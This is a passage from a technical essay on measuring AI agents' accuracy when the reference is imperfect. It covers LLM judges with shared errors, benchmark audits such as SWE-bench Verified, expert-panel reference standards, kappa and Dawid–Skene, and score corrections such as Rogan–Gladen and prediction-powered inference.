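Kim and colleagues then scored models against the answers of another model, the judge. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or model family, because wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct. It understated the accuracy of more accurate models because their correct answers counted as wrong whenever its own were wrong.

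This pattern contradicts Bratko and Guid's model, which assumes independent errors. Under that assumption, a judge would understate the accuracy of every agent that does better than random guessing, as it did for all three players in their example. A judge overstates an agent's accuracy only if the two give the same wrong answer more often than the agent is right and the judge is wrong. Kim and colleagues found this for weaker models, so the reassuring result for chess players does not apply to language models.

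Shared errors can also put a worse agent ahead of a better one, as the earlier two-option example showed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found such a reversal in a test of 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. Each model answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The judges marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing a solution, and the multiple-choice answers were used to measure each model's accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

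To see whether this was a general pattern, they measured the similarity of each judge and model by how much more often the two agreed than independent models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means they agree completely. In the earlier example, where expected agreement was 82%, observed agreement of 90% would give a similarity of 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

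The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges more. After controlling for multiple-choice accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, all statistically significant. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of accuracy on free answers, so the control may have removed only part of the legitimate effect. Even so, a judge from outside the set of models under test may not be neutral.

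Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend checking the error rates of each judge-model pair against known answers.

### Rival references that share their errors

Comparing a reference with a rival is also a weaker test when the two make the same errors. Suppose two references are each right on 90% of two-option decisions. An evaluator without trusted labels sees only how often they disagree, and may estimate their error rate by assuming they err independently and equally often.

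| Both wrong | They disagree | Estimated error rate of each | Actual error rate of each | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 18% | 10% | 10% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 10% | 94.4% |
| 9% | 2% | 1.0% | 10% | 90.8% |

The more errors the two share, the more accurate they both appear. When a decision has one right option and they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate on such decisions is at least half their disagreement rate. But their error rate could be high even if they always agreed, because they could be making the same errors.

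The same problem affects a jury, which combines several verdicts by majority vote. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had language models vote repeatedly on which of two answers was better. They measured the correlation between the votes' errors, which is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be difficult for judges, the correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models.

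Correlations this high remove most of the benefit of voting. If five jurors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. In the model that Yang and colleagues use for correlated votes, a correlation of 0.7 reduces this to 80.7%.

The paper's example is Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on LLMBar was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is limited evidence because the model is right less than half the time. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%. A comparison across all the juries of repeated votes is stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. Predictions that used the measured correlation were typically off by 0.8 and 0.4 points.

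Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than independent voting would predict, so their errors were not independent either. One reason may be that the jurors all received the same prompt. Before relying on a jury or a rival reference, an evaluator should measure how often the models are wrong on the same cases, which requires trusted labels for some of the cases.

### Repeatability and accuracy

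A reference is repeatable if it gives the same verdict each time it scores the same decision. Repeatability is easy to measure because doing so requires no trusted labels, but a repeatable reference can repeat the same mistake. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B gave almost the same verdicts every time, but its accuracy was no better than chance.

Inconsistent verdicts reveal more about a judge's errors than consistent ones. Yang and colleagues showed judges the same two answers in both orders. Qwen3-1.7B changed its preference in 32% of cases, and MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, did so in 14.7%. When a judge changes its preference, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, so the error rate across both orders is at least 16% for Qwen3-1.7B and at least about 7% for MiniMax-M2.7. Qwen3-1.7B's actual error rate was much higher, about 54% in the main test.

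Some reliability statistics are even less informative about the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, examined KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank a set of answers. On one set, KR-20 was 0.5223 for a judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for perfectly correct verdicts, so an evaluator who interpreted it as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect judge just as poorly.

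KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72% while the coefficient ranged from 0.01, for answers of nearly equal quality, to 0.68, for answers of widely varying quality. Zhu recommends also computing such a coefficient on correct verdicts and reporting both values.

### Cases with exact solutions

Exact solutions reveal a reference model's errors even when the model repeats them at every search depth and on every run, and other models make them too. In chess, computed tables give exact solutions for endgames with few pieces. Each position is won, drawn or lost under perfect play, and Riis calls a move a serious mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. A move that only delays a win does not count as a serious mistake.

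To test an engine, an evaluator can take endgame positions from the agent's games, let the engine choose a move in each, and look up the result before and after the move in endgame tables. The share of serious mistakes is the engine's error rate on those positions. Many engines can consult endgame tables, so the evaluator has to switch this off, or the test will only show that the engine can look up the answers. If the engine makes no serious mistake in 300 independent positions, its error rate on such positions is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

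Evaluators can also use the tables to check apparent losses. Suppose the engine rates its own move at +6 pawns and the agent's at +4, but the tables show that both moves win. The agent's move then counts as a two-pawn loss, even though the result under perfect play is unchanged. If such cases are common, the agent's average loss in won positions is too high.

An engine's record in simple endgames may not reflect how well it plays in a crowded middlegame, which no table covers. The tables also treat all drawing moves as equal. Riis points out that against a fallible opponent, one drawing move may be harder to answer than another and so win more often. Which move is better depends on the opponent, which the tables don't take into account.

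An evaluator can test a language-model judge on cases built so that the correct verdicts are known. Zhu wrote 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Each answer included a random selection of the claims on its list. Zhu replaced some of the missing claims with sentences on the same subject that said something different, so the judge could not rely on topic or length alone. Zhu knew the correct verdict on each claim from how the answer was built.

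The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 15.5%), a specificity of 89.6%, and rejected 0.1% of those present, a sensitivity of 99.9%. Almost all of its errors therefore raised the score. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, which suggests that rewriting a few items could remove many of the errors.

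Constructed cases have to be hard enough to produce errors. On an earlier, easier version of Zhu's set, judges from the same family made almost no errors. Constructed cases also contain only the kinds of mistakes their author thought to include, so the error rate on real answers may be different.

### Auditing verdicts by hand

A hand audit can cover real cases, but its result depends on how the evaluator selects them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source software projects. The agent reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and automated tests then accept or reject the change. These tests are the reference, and the audit checked whether they reject correct solutions.

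OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so correct solutions without it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

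The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which o3 did not solve consistently. Tests that reject correct solutions make a problem hard to solve, so these problems were the most likely to have such tests. The audit provides no direct evidence about the other 362. The rate for all 500 problems could be anywhere from 16.4% (82 problems), if none of those are flawed, to 88.8%, if all of them are. It is probably much closer to 16.4%, because o3 solved the other problems consistently.

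The selection also hides the opposite error, tests that accept wrong solutions, because o3 will appear to solve those problems every time and they will never reach the auditors. The audit can therefore show that the tests have imperfect sensitivity, but it provides almost no evidence about their specificity.

To estimate the rate for the whole set, OpenAI would also have had to audit a random sample of the other problems and weight the two groups by size:

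overall rate = (138/500) × 59.4% + (362/500) × rate among the other problems

If 5 of 100 randomly chosen problems from the second group were flawed, the overall estimate would be about 20%. Reviewing accepted solutions as well as rejected ones would reveal both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

Flawed tests can also favour a model that saw the original solution in training. Such a model can meet an arbitrary requirement that an equally capable model without that exposure will fail to meet. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. As with shared errors, a model scores higher for resembling the reference. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now marks the benchmark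 as "Flawed".

An audit needs its own check before an evaluator treats its verdicts as trusted labels, because auditors make mistakes too. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems to remove these same faults, and the 500 problems it kept still included the 82 flawed ones. Experts who look at the same case also often disagree, and a second group may apply a different standard from the first.

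## Using an expert panel as the reference

Many decisions have no engine to value the options and no exact solution to look up, so an evaluator can ask a panel of experts instead. Medical researchers do this when no single test can establish whether a patient has a disease. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that used such panels. Only 14 (17%) gave complete information on who sat on the panel, what the members saw and how they decided, and reporting did not improve over the years.

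| Feature of the panel | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Kinds of information the experts received | 98% |
| How the panel reached its decisions | 88% |
| Number of experts | 78% |
| Fields of expertise | 75% |
| Whether the experts saw all test results | 65% |
| How the panel handled disagreements | 36% |

### Choosing the experts and what they see

Of the 63 studies that gave the number of experts, 29 used two and 18 used three. Bertens and colleagues consider this low, since researchers only need a panel when the diagnosis is difficult. They advise covering every relevant field, using an odd number of experts if the panel votes, and keeping the same members for all cases. If that is too much work, the panel can at least keep one member or one field of expertise for every case. The evaluator should also report each expert's field and years of experience, because many studies called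 their panel members experts without giving evidence of their expertise.

The whole panel does not have to see every case. In 22 studies it saw only some of the patients, usually those whom individual members had found hard to diagnose. This saves time, but the evaluator should set the selection rule in advance, which only three studies did.

Nearly all the panels worked from written summaries, and nine studies also supplied raw material such as X-ray images. About a quarter of the panels also saw what happened to the patient later. Bertens and colleagues say that such follow-up can make the final diagnosis more credible. It helps when the panel is establishing a fact, such as whether a patient had heart failure. But when the panel is judging whether a decision was good, knowing how it turned out can cause the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, so the experts should see only what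 the agent could have known at the time.

### Voting alone and reaching a consensus

Experts can vote separately, discuss each case together, or do one after the other. Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, tried the combined approach on 11 patients from a memory clinic. Three experts worked alone, giving each patient's syndrome, its cause and its course over two years, and stating how certain they were. They then met to discuss every case they disagreed on.

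Before the meeting, all three experts gave the same answer to 52% of the questions on average. Afterwards they did so for 94%, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. The rise in agreement was partly a result of the procedure, because a facilitator kept the discussion going until everyone agreed. Handels and colleagues had no trusted labels, so they could not check whether the agreed diagnoses were more accurate than the original ones. One expert also felt that the members had not shared equally in the discussion.

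Discussion can correct an oversight, for example when one expert points out a test result that another missed. It can also spread one confident member's mistake to the rest of the panel. Bertens and colleagues found no good evidence on whether joint or separate decisions are better. A cautious evaluator therefore records each expert's verdict and confidence before any discussion, and stores the agreed verdict separately. The phrase "consensus diagnosis" does not fully describe the procedure, because some studies used it for a discussion and others for any panel verdict.

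The panel also needs a rule for handling disagreements before it starts. Studies in the review called in another expert, supplied more information, took a vote or continued the discussion. One cardiovascular study counted the disease as absent whenever its panel disagreed, so all the errors from that rule are in the same direction. The evaluator can check whether the panel's verdicts are repeatable by giving it some of the same cases again later, without showing it the first verdicts.

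### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time on cases with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Now suppose some cases mislead all three experts, making them all wrong on the same 15% of cases. Each expert's accuracy stays at 80% if each errs independently on 5.9% of the remaining cases. The majority is then right only 84.2% of the time.

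| | Independent errors | All wrong together on 15% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One expert is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Two experts agree with each other | 68% | 90.6% |

As with the juries of language models, adding experts barely helps when they share errors, and no panel of this kind can do better than 85%.

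An evaluator can save effort by asking two experts first and asking a third only when they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, as long as the third expert doesn't know how the others voted. If the experts' errors are independent, the method needs an average of 2.32 verdicts per case instead of three.

### When the experts see the agent's answer

An expert who sees the agent's answer may adopt it, and the agent is then partly scored against itself. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. With two possible answers, they agree on 62% of cases. If the expert simply accepts the agent's answer in a quarter of cases, agreement rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 62% = 71.5%. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 74% to 80.5%. Both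 agents score higher, and the gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 9.

Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023), in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, state that panel members must not know the result of the test under evaluation. Of the 53 studies in the Bertens review that described what their panels saw, 21 gave the experts all the information, including that result, and only 23 specifically withheld it.

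Withholding a useful test result from a panel may lead it to make more mistakes. To address this, panels in two of the reviewed studies gave one verdict before seeing the result and another after. The difference shows how much the result influenced the panel. An earlier verdict can also influence a later one. In the memory-clinic study, the experts diagnosed each patient based on the first visit before they made the final diagnosis, and they rated the influence of the first diagnosis on the final one at 5.7 out of 10.

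If the agent writes a free-form answer, the experts have to read it to grade it. The evaluator can still hide which agent wrote it and ask the experts to write down what a good answer would contain before they see the agent's.

Expert labels can change considerably while the average score stays about the same. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) compared an AI system's output with the marks of five readers, who had marked cell nuclei in images of breast tissue, first without and later with suggestions from a different algorithm. In 19.6% of 5,188 paired readings, a reader agreed with the AI system in one round and disagreed in the other. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled, so average agreement was about 55% in both rounds. The study cannot isolate the effect of the suggestions, because the round without them always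 came first and some readers would probably have changed their minds anyway.

### Forcing uncertain cases into yes or no

Of the 58 studies in the Bertens review that described their categories, 33 recorded only whether the disease was present. The other 25 also recorded degrees of certainty, using up to six categories. A yes-or-no label discards the degree of certainty and can bias the score.

Suppose a panel is certain and correct about 60 of 100 cases. For each of the other 40, it considers "yes" 60% likely, and "yes" is correct for 24 of them. One agent gets the 60 clear cases right and answers "yes" to the rest, so its true accuracy is 84%. A second agent gets all 100 right.

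| Treatment of the 40 uncertain cases | Agent that always follows the likelier answer | Perfect agent |
|---|---|---|
| *True accuracy* | *84%* | *100%* |
| Labelled "yes" | 100% | 84% |
| Counted as 0.6 "yes" and 0.4 "no" | 84% | 80.8% |
| Left out | 100% | 100% |

Forced labels cause dichotomisation bias: they raise the first agent's score when it matches the panel's guesses, and lower the second's when it is right and the panel's guess is wrong. Using the panel's probabilities as weights corrects the first agent's score if the probabilities are accurate. The score of the second, perfect agent is still too low, because the panel lacks the knowledge to recognise all its correct answers.

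Leaving out the uncertain cases makes the two agents look equally good. Stahlmann and colleagues warn of a related problem when researchers exclude patients for whom the test itself gives an unclear result. Mainly the clear cases remain, so the test looks more accurate than it would be in practice.

Studies sometimes force a mixed answer into a single category before computing a score. Handels and colleagues counted a mixed diagnosis of Alzheimer's and vascular disease as either of the two, to help the experts agree. An evaluator who records the mixed answer as its own category can still merge it with another category later.

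### Kappa

Two experts who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieve:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The formula has the same form as the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues but defines chance agreement differently, as the agreement expected if each expert kept their overall proportion of "yes" answers but assigned them to cases at random. If each of two experts says "yes" in a proportion q of cases, chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)². Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two experts.

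Kappa depends on the proportion of bad decisions in the set as well as on the experts. Suppose two experts each judge 90% of good decisions and 90% of bad ones correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 82% of cases, whatever the proportion of bad decisions. Kappa is 0.64 if half the decisions are bad, 0.39 if 10% are bad, and 0.25 if 5% are bad. A low kappa on a set with few bad decisions is therefore weak evidence that the experts are unreliable, and kappas from sets with different proportions of bad decisions are not directly comparable.

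Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, work in the other direction and infer the accuracy of experts from their kappa and the share of positive cases. They assume that the experts' errors are independent once the patient's true condition is given. In the simplest case, with two possible answers and experts who are equally accurate on both,

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

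The earlier estimate for two rival references used the same calculation, and shared errors distort the result here too. For the experts who were all wrong together on 15% of cases, the calculation gives an accuracy of 95% instead of the true 80%. If yes and no were equally common, their kappa would be 0.81, compared with 0.36 for experts who were also 80% accurate but made independent errors.

### The Dawid–Skene model

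A majority vote gives every expert the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model estimates how accurate each expert is, and how likely each answer is to be right, from the experts' verdicts alone. It works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict.
2. Treat these answers as correct and calculate how common each answer is and how often each expert gets it right. Good and bad decisions get separate rates.
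3. Use those rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each answer in every case. An accurate expert's verdict shifts the probability more than an inaccurate one's.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now weighting each answer by its probability, until the figures stop changing.

Suppose experts A, B and C judge 1,000 cases in which "yes" and "no" are equally common. All three agree on 490 cases. C disagrees with the other two on 330, A on 90 and B on 90. If we take the majority as correct, A and B are each right 91% of the time and C is right 67% of the time.

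With these rates, the majority is 98% likely to be right when C dissents but only 67% likely when A dissents, because A and B then cancel each other out and only C's weak verdict remains. Recalculating the experts' accuracy with these probabilities gives 90.1% for A and B and 61.5% for C. Further rounds bring the estimates to 90%, 90% and 60%, the accuracies used to construct the example.

The method works because how often experts agree depends on how accurate they are. A and B agree on 82% of cases, but each agrees with C on only 58%. If errors are independent and the experts do better than chance, the best explanation is that C is the least accurate.

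At least three experts are needed if the same people judge every case. With two possible answers, three experts have six accuracy rates, and the proportion of "yes" cases is a seventh unknown. Their verdicts form eight patterns whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent figures. Two experts provide only three figures for five unknowns. With exactly three experts, no figures are left over to test the assumption of independence.

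That assumption is the model's main weakness. For the three experts who are all wrong together on 15% of cases, the model estimates that each is 95% accurate and that their majority verdict is right 99% of the time. The true figures are 80% and 84%. The estimates reproduce the experts' pattern of verdicts perfectly, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the error.

Shared errors can reverse the ranking of the experts. Suppose A and B were trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, while C is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs. C agrees with them on 74% of cases. The model's accuracy estimates are then 100% for A and B and 74% for C.

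Medical statisticians apply the same reasoning to diagnostic tests. They call their models latent-class models because the patient's true class is hidden. Some of these models allow for shared errors, but Olayinka notes that their estimates can change materially with the kind of dependence the statistician assumes. An evaluator can use a sample of trusted labels to detect shared errors and to correct the agent's score.

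### How physicians disagree in HealthBench

In HealthBench, a test of language models' medical answers, physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Since 77% of the verdicts were positive, this corresponds to a kappa of slightly under 0.4.

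Differences between the criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation in verdicts, while differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4%. Removing the votes of seven outlier physicians changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement.

The remaining 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the answer being graded. They go too far in attributing all of it to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within the same physician. Even if the physicians had agreed on everything, the remainder would still have been large, because good answers would have received different verdicts from bad ones.

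Their most useful result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified the kind of uncertainty in some of the conversations, which covered 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% |

Adding the missing facts to a case should therefore reduce disagreement, but it may only do so modestly, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Surprisingly, genuine medical ambiguity made no difference, possibly because the physicians were applying a written criterion and can agree on whether an answer meets it even when the best treatment is unclear.

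Because 94.1% of the cases had only two physician graders, there was usually no majority to show which of them held the unusual view. No physician graded the same case twice, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from individual physicians grading inconsistently. The amount could be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists matched their own earlier reading of borderline breast samples only 53% of the time.

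### When a model agrees with physicians more than they agree with each other

Low agreement between experts is easy for a language model to match or exceed. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians in HealthBench about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. They also cite an evaluation of medical tasks in which a jury of language models had a reliability of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

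Such comparisons do not show how often a model is right. Suppose physicians answer 100 cases independently. On 80 of them, each physician has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 20, a common misconception lowers that chance to 30%. Two physicians then agree on 77% of cases, and a perfect model agrees with a physician on 78%. A model that always gives physicians' most common answer, even when it is wrong, agrees with a physician on 86% but is right on only 80 of the 100 cases. Both models agree with physicians more often than physicians agree with each other, but the less accurate model does so by a much wider margin.

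Replacing physician raters with a model can also change a study's results. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to AI Consult, a tool that warns of possible errors, and independent physicians rated visits from both groups. By the physicians' ratings, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. By GPT-4.1's ratings, the reductions were 19% and 22%. If the physicians' ratings contained more random error, they would have made a real difference look smaller. But AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which is from the same company as GPT-4.1, and the two models may share biases about what counts as good care. In that case, GPT-4.1's ratings would have overstated the benefit. We can't tell from agreement rates which explanation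 is correct.

### Replacing a physician on the panel

Another way to compare a model with experts is to treat it as a member of the panel. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, tested this with medical cases in which the agent must judge how urgently someone needs care. The four options are to monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Physicians could also choose two neighbouring options if both were reasonable. Five emergency physicians from a pool of 20 independently rated each of 667 cases, and the panel's verdict was the median of their ratings.

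Linzmayer and colleagues classed 450 of these cases as having a consensus and 217 as ambiguous. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can account for how far apart two ratings are. Alpha was 0.863 for the consensus cases and 0.041 for the ambiguous ones. The difference is large partly because the researchers had sorted the cases by how much the physicians agreed.

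Replacing one physician at a time with a model on the ambiguous cases raised the panel's agreement, measured by alpha, for all 12 models, by between 0.001 and 0.096. The panel's verdict changed in 32% to 39% of replacements. A larger rise in agreement did not mean fewer changed verdicts. GPT-4.1 raised alpha by 0.093 and Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.001, yet each changed the verdict in about 36% of replacements.

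These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often replacing one physician with another would have changed the panel's verdict. When a panel is closely divided, almost any replacement might change it.

A small review suggests that the panel's median should not count as a trusted label for such cases. Linzmayer and colleagues selected 20 of the most ambiguous ones and showed GPT-5.4 all the physicians' ratings before it chose an answer. A physician who reviewed the cases agreed with GPT-5.4 on 10 of them and with the panel's median on 6. One reviewer and 20 cases are too few to establish that GPT-5.4 was better than the panel.

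### Scoring mistakes and defensible choices

A divided panel can mean that some experts are mistaken, or that more than one option is acceptable. The evaluator should score these two cases differently, even though the votes may be identical.

Suppose three of five experts would send a patient to the emergency department and two would arrange an appointment within 48 hours. If only one of these choices is right, the two were equally likely to be right beforehand, and each expert is independently right 80% of the time, then the majority is right with a probability of 80%. An agent that chooses the emergency department should therefore get 0.8 points and one that chooses the appointment 0.2, rather than the 0.6 and 0.4 that the vote shares would give. If both choices are defensible, each should get the full point, and only an agent that chooses something else, such as telling the patient to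 stay at home, has made a mistake.

The evaluator can identify the kind of disagreement by asking each expert whether the other choice would also be acceptable. AcuityBench does this in advance by letting experts choose two neighbouring answers. Showing experts the same case again later reveals inconsistency, and adding missing information shows whether they had made different assumptions about it.

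In AcuityBench, 170 of the cases with a settled label had two acceptable answers, and the models chose one of the two 74% to 91% of the time. Random guessing would succeed on half of these cases, compared with a quarter of cases where only one of the four answers is right. Linzmayer and colleagues therefore report the two-answer cases separately, so that easier scoring doesn't raise the main result.

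Some disagreements remain, with each side convinced that the other is wrong. The evaluator can score the agent under both views. If an agent is right on 70 of 80 settled cases and takes one side on each of 20 unresolved ones, its accuracy lies between 70% and 90%. A single figure would depend on which experts the evaluator chose to believe.

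## Correcting the score with a sample of trusted labels

Expert panels, exact solutions and hand audits usually cost too much to use on every decision. An evaluator can use them to label a few hundred decisions, and use those labels to correct the score that a cheap judge produced from thousands. The decisions that have both a judge's verdict and a trusted label form the calibration set.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

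In Fiedler's formula from the first section, a judge's pass rate depends on the agent's true accuracy and on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Collecting the terms that contain the true accuracy gives

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + true accuracy × J

where J is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. An evaluator who knows both rates can solve this for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

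Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the share of decisions that the judge would pass if all of them were bad. The judge's errors also shrink the differences between agents' scores, and dividing by J reverses this.

Suppose a judge passes 830 of an agent's 1,000 decisions. The calibration set contains 100 good decisions, of which the judge passes 90, and 100 bad ones, of which it rejects 80. Sensitivity is then 0.9, specificity 0.8 and J 0.7, so

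corrected accuracy = (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.90

The interval has to allow for three uncertain figures, because the evaluator estimated the pass rate, the sensitivity and the specificity from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − A)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b + A² × Se(1 − Se)/g] / J²

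Here p is the pass rate over n verdicts, A is the corrected accuracy, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad decisions in the calibration set.

| Source of uncertainty | Term before dividing by J² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, from 1,000 verdicts | 0.83 × 0.17 / 1,000 = 0.000141 | 16% |
| Specificity, from 100 bad decisions | 0.1² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.000016 | 2% |
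| Sensitivity, from 100 good decisions | 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 = 0.000729 | 82% |

The terms add up to 0.000886. Dividing by 0.49 gives a variance of 0.00181 and a standard error of 0.043, so the 95% interval is 0.90 ± 0.08, or 0.82 to 0.98. The uncorrected score with its usual interval is 0.83 ± 0.02, which excludes 0.90. That interval is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty about the evaluator's errors. The corrected interval includes 0.83, so the raw score could still be about right.

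Error in the sensitivity contributes most to the error in the corrected accuracy, because most of this agent's decisions are good and the sensitivity affects how all of those are scored. The standard error of the sensitivity is 0.03. If the true sensitivity were 0.93, the corrected accuracy would be 0.86, and if it were 0.87, the corrected accuracy would be 0.94.

With small samples, this simple interval can be too narrow. Lee and colleagues therefore add one success and one failure to the counts behind each of the judge's rates, add about two of each to the verdicts, and shift the centre slightly. In the example, their interval, capped at 1, runs from 0.83 to 1.00. Clustered decisions need an even wider interval, as a later section explains.

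Without correction, the judge's score is too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true accuracy of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 67% for the judge in the example. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, for which the errors cancel at 75%. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, with 1,000 verdicts and 200 trusted labels per simulation. At all but a few levels, the raw score's 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every level.

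### Where to spend the labels

More verdicts from the judge would hardly help in the example. Ten thousand instead of one thousand would only narrow the interval from ±0.083 to ±0.077, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Moving labels from bad decisions to good ones helps more. Lee and colleagues show that when both rates are close to 1, the interval is shortest at about

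bad labels / good labels = (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

In the example this ratio is 0.29, or about 45 bad decisions and 155 good ones, which narrows the interval to ±0.071 with the same 200 labels. Applying the rule requires rough values for the judge's rates, so they suggest starting with a pilot of about ten decisions of each kind.

This split can be hard to arrange because the evaluator doesn't know which decisions are good before labelling them. Picking extra decisions that the judge passed would make the sample overstate the judge's sensitivity. Constructed cases, like the short science answers that Zhu wrote, allow an exact split, but they are only useful if the judge makes errors on them as often as on real ones.

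### Prediction-powered inference

If the trusted labels cover a random sample of the agent's own decisions, the evaluator can correct the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge is off on average in the labelled sample and adjusts the large sample by that amount:

PPI estimate = pass rate on unlabelled decisions + (labelled accuracy − pass rate on labelled decisions)

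Suppose the evaluator labels 200 random decisions and finds that 176 (88%) are good, while the judge passed 162 (81%) of them. The judge's pass rate is 7 points too low in this sample, so the evaluator adds 7 points to the judge's 83% pass rate on the unlabelled decisions and estimates that 90% are good.

The same formula works when the reference gives numerical values. If an engine estimates an average loss of 12 centipawns, and trusted analysis of a random subset shows that the engine overstates the loss by 4 centipawns on average, the corrected average loss is 8 centipawns.

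Another way to read the example is that the labels alone give 88%, and PPI adds 2 points because the judge passed 2 points more of the unlabelled decisions than of the labelled ones. The labelled sample was apparently a little harder than average. But when the judge is poor, those 2 points may be mostly noise, and adding them in full can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight, λ:

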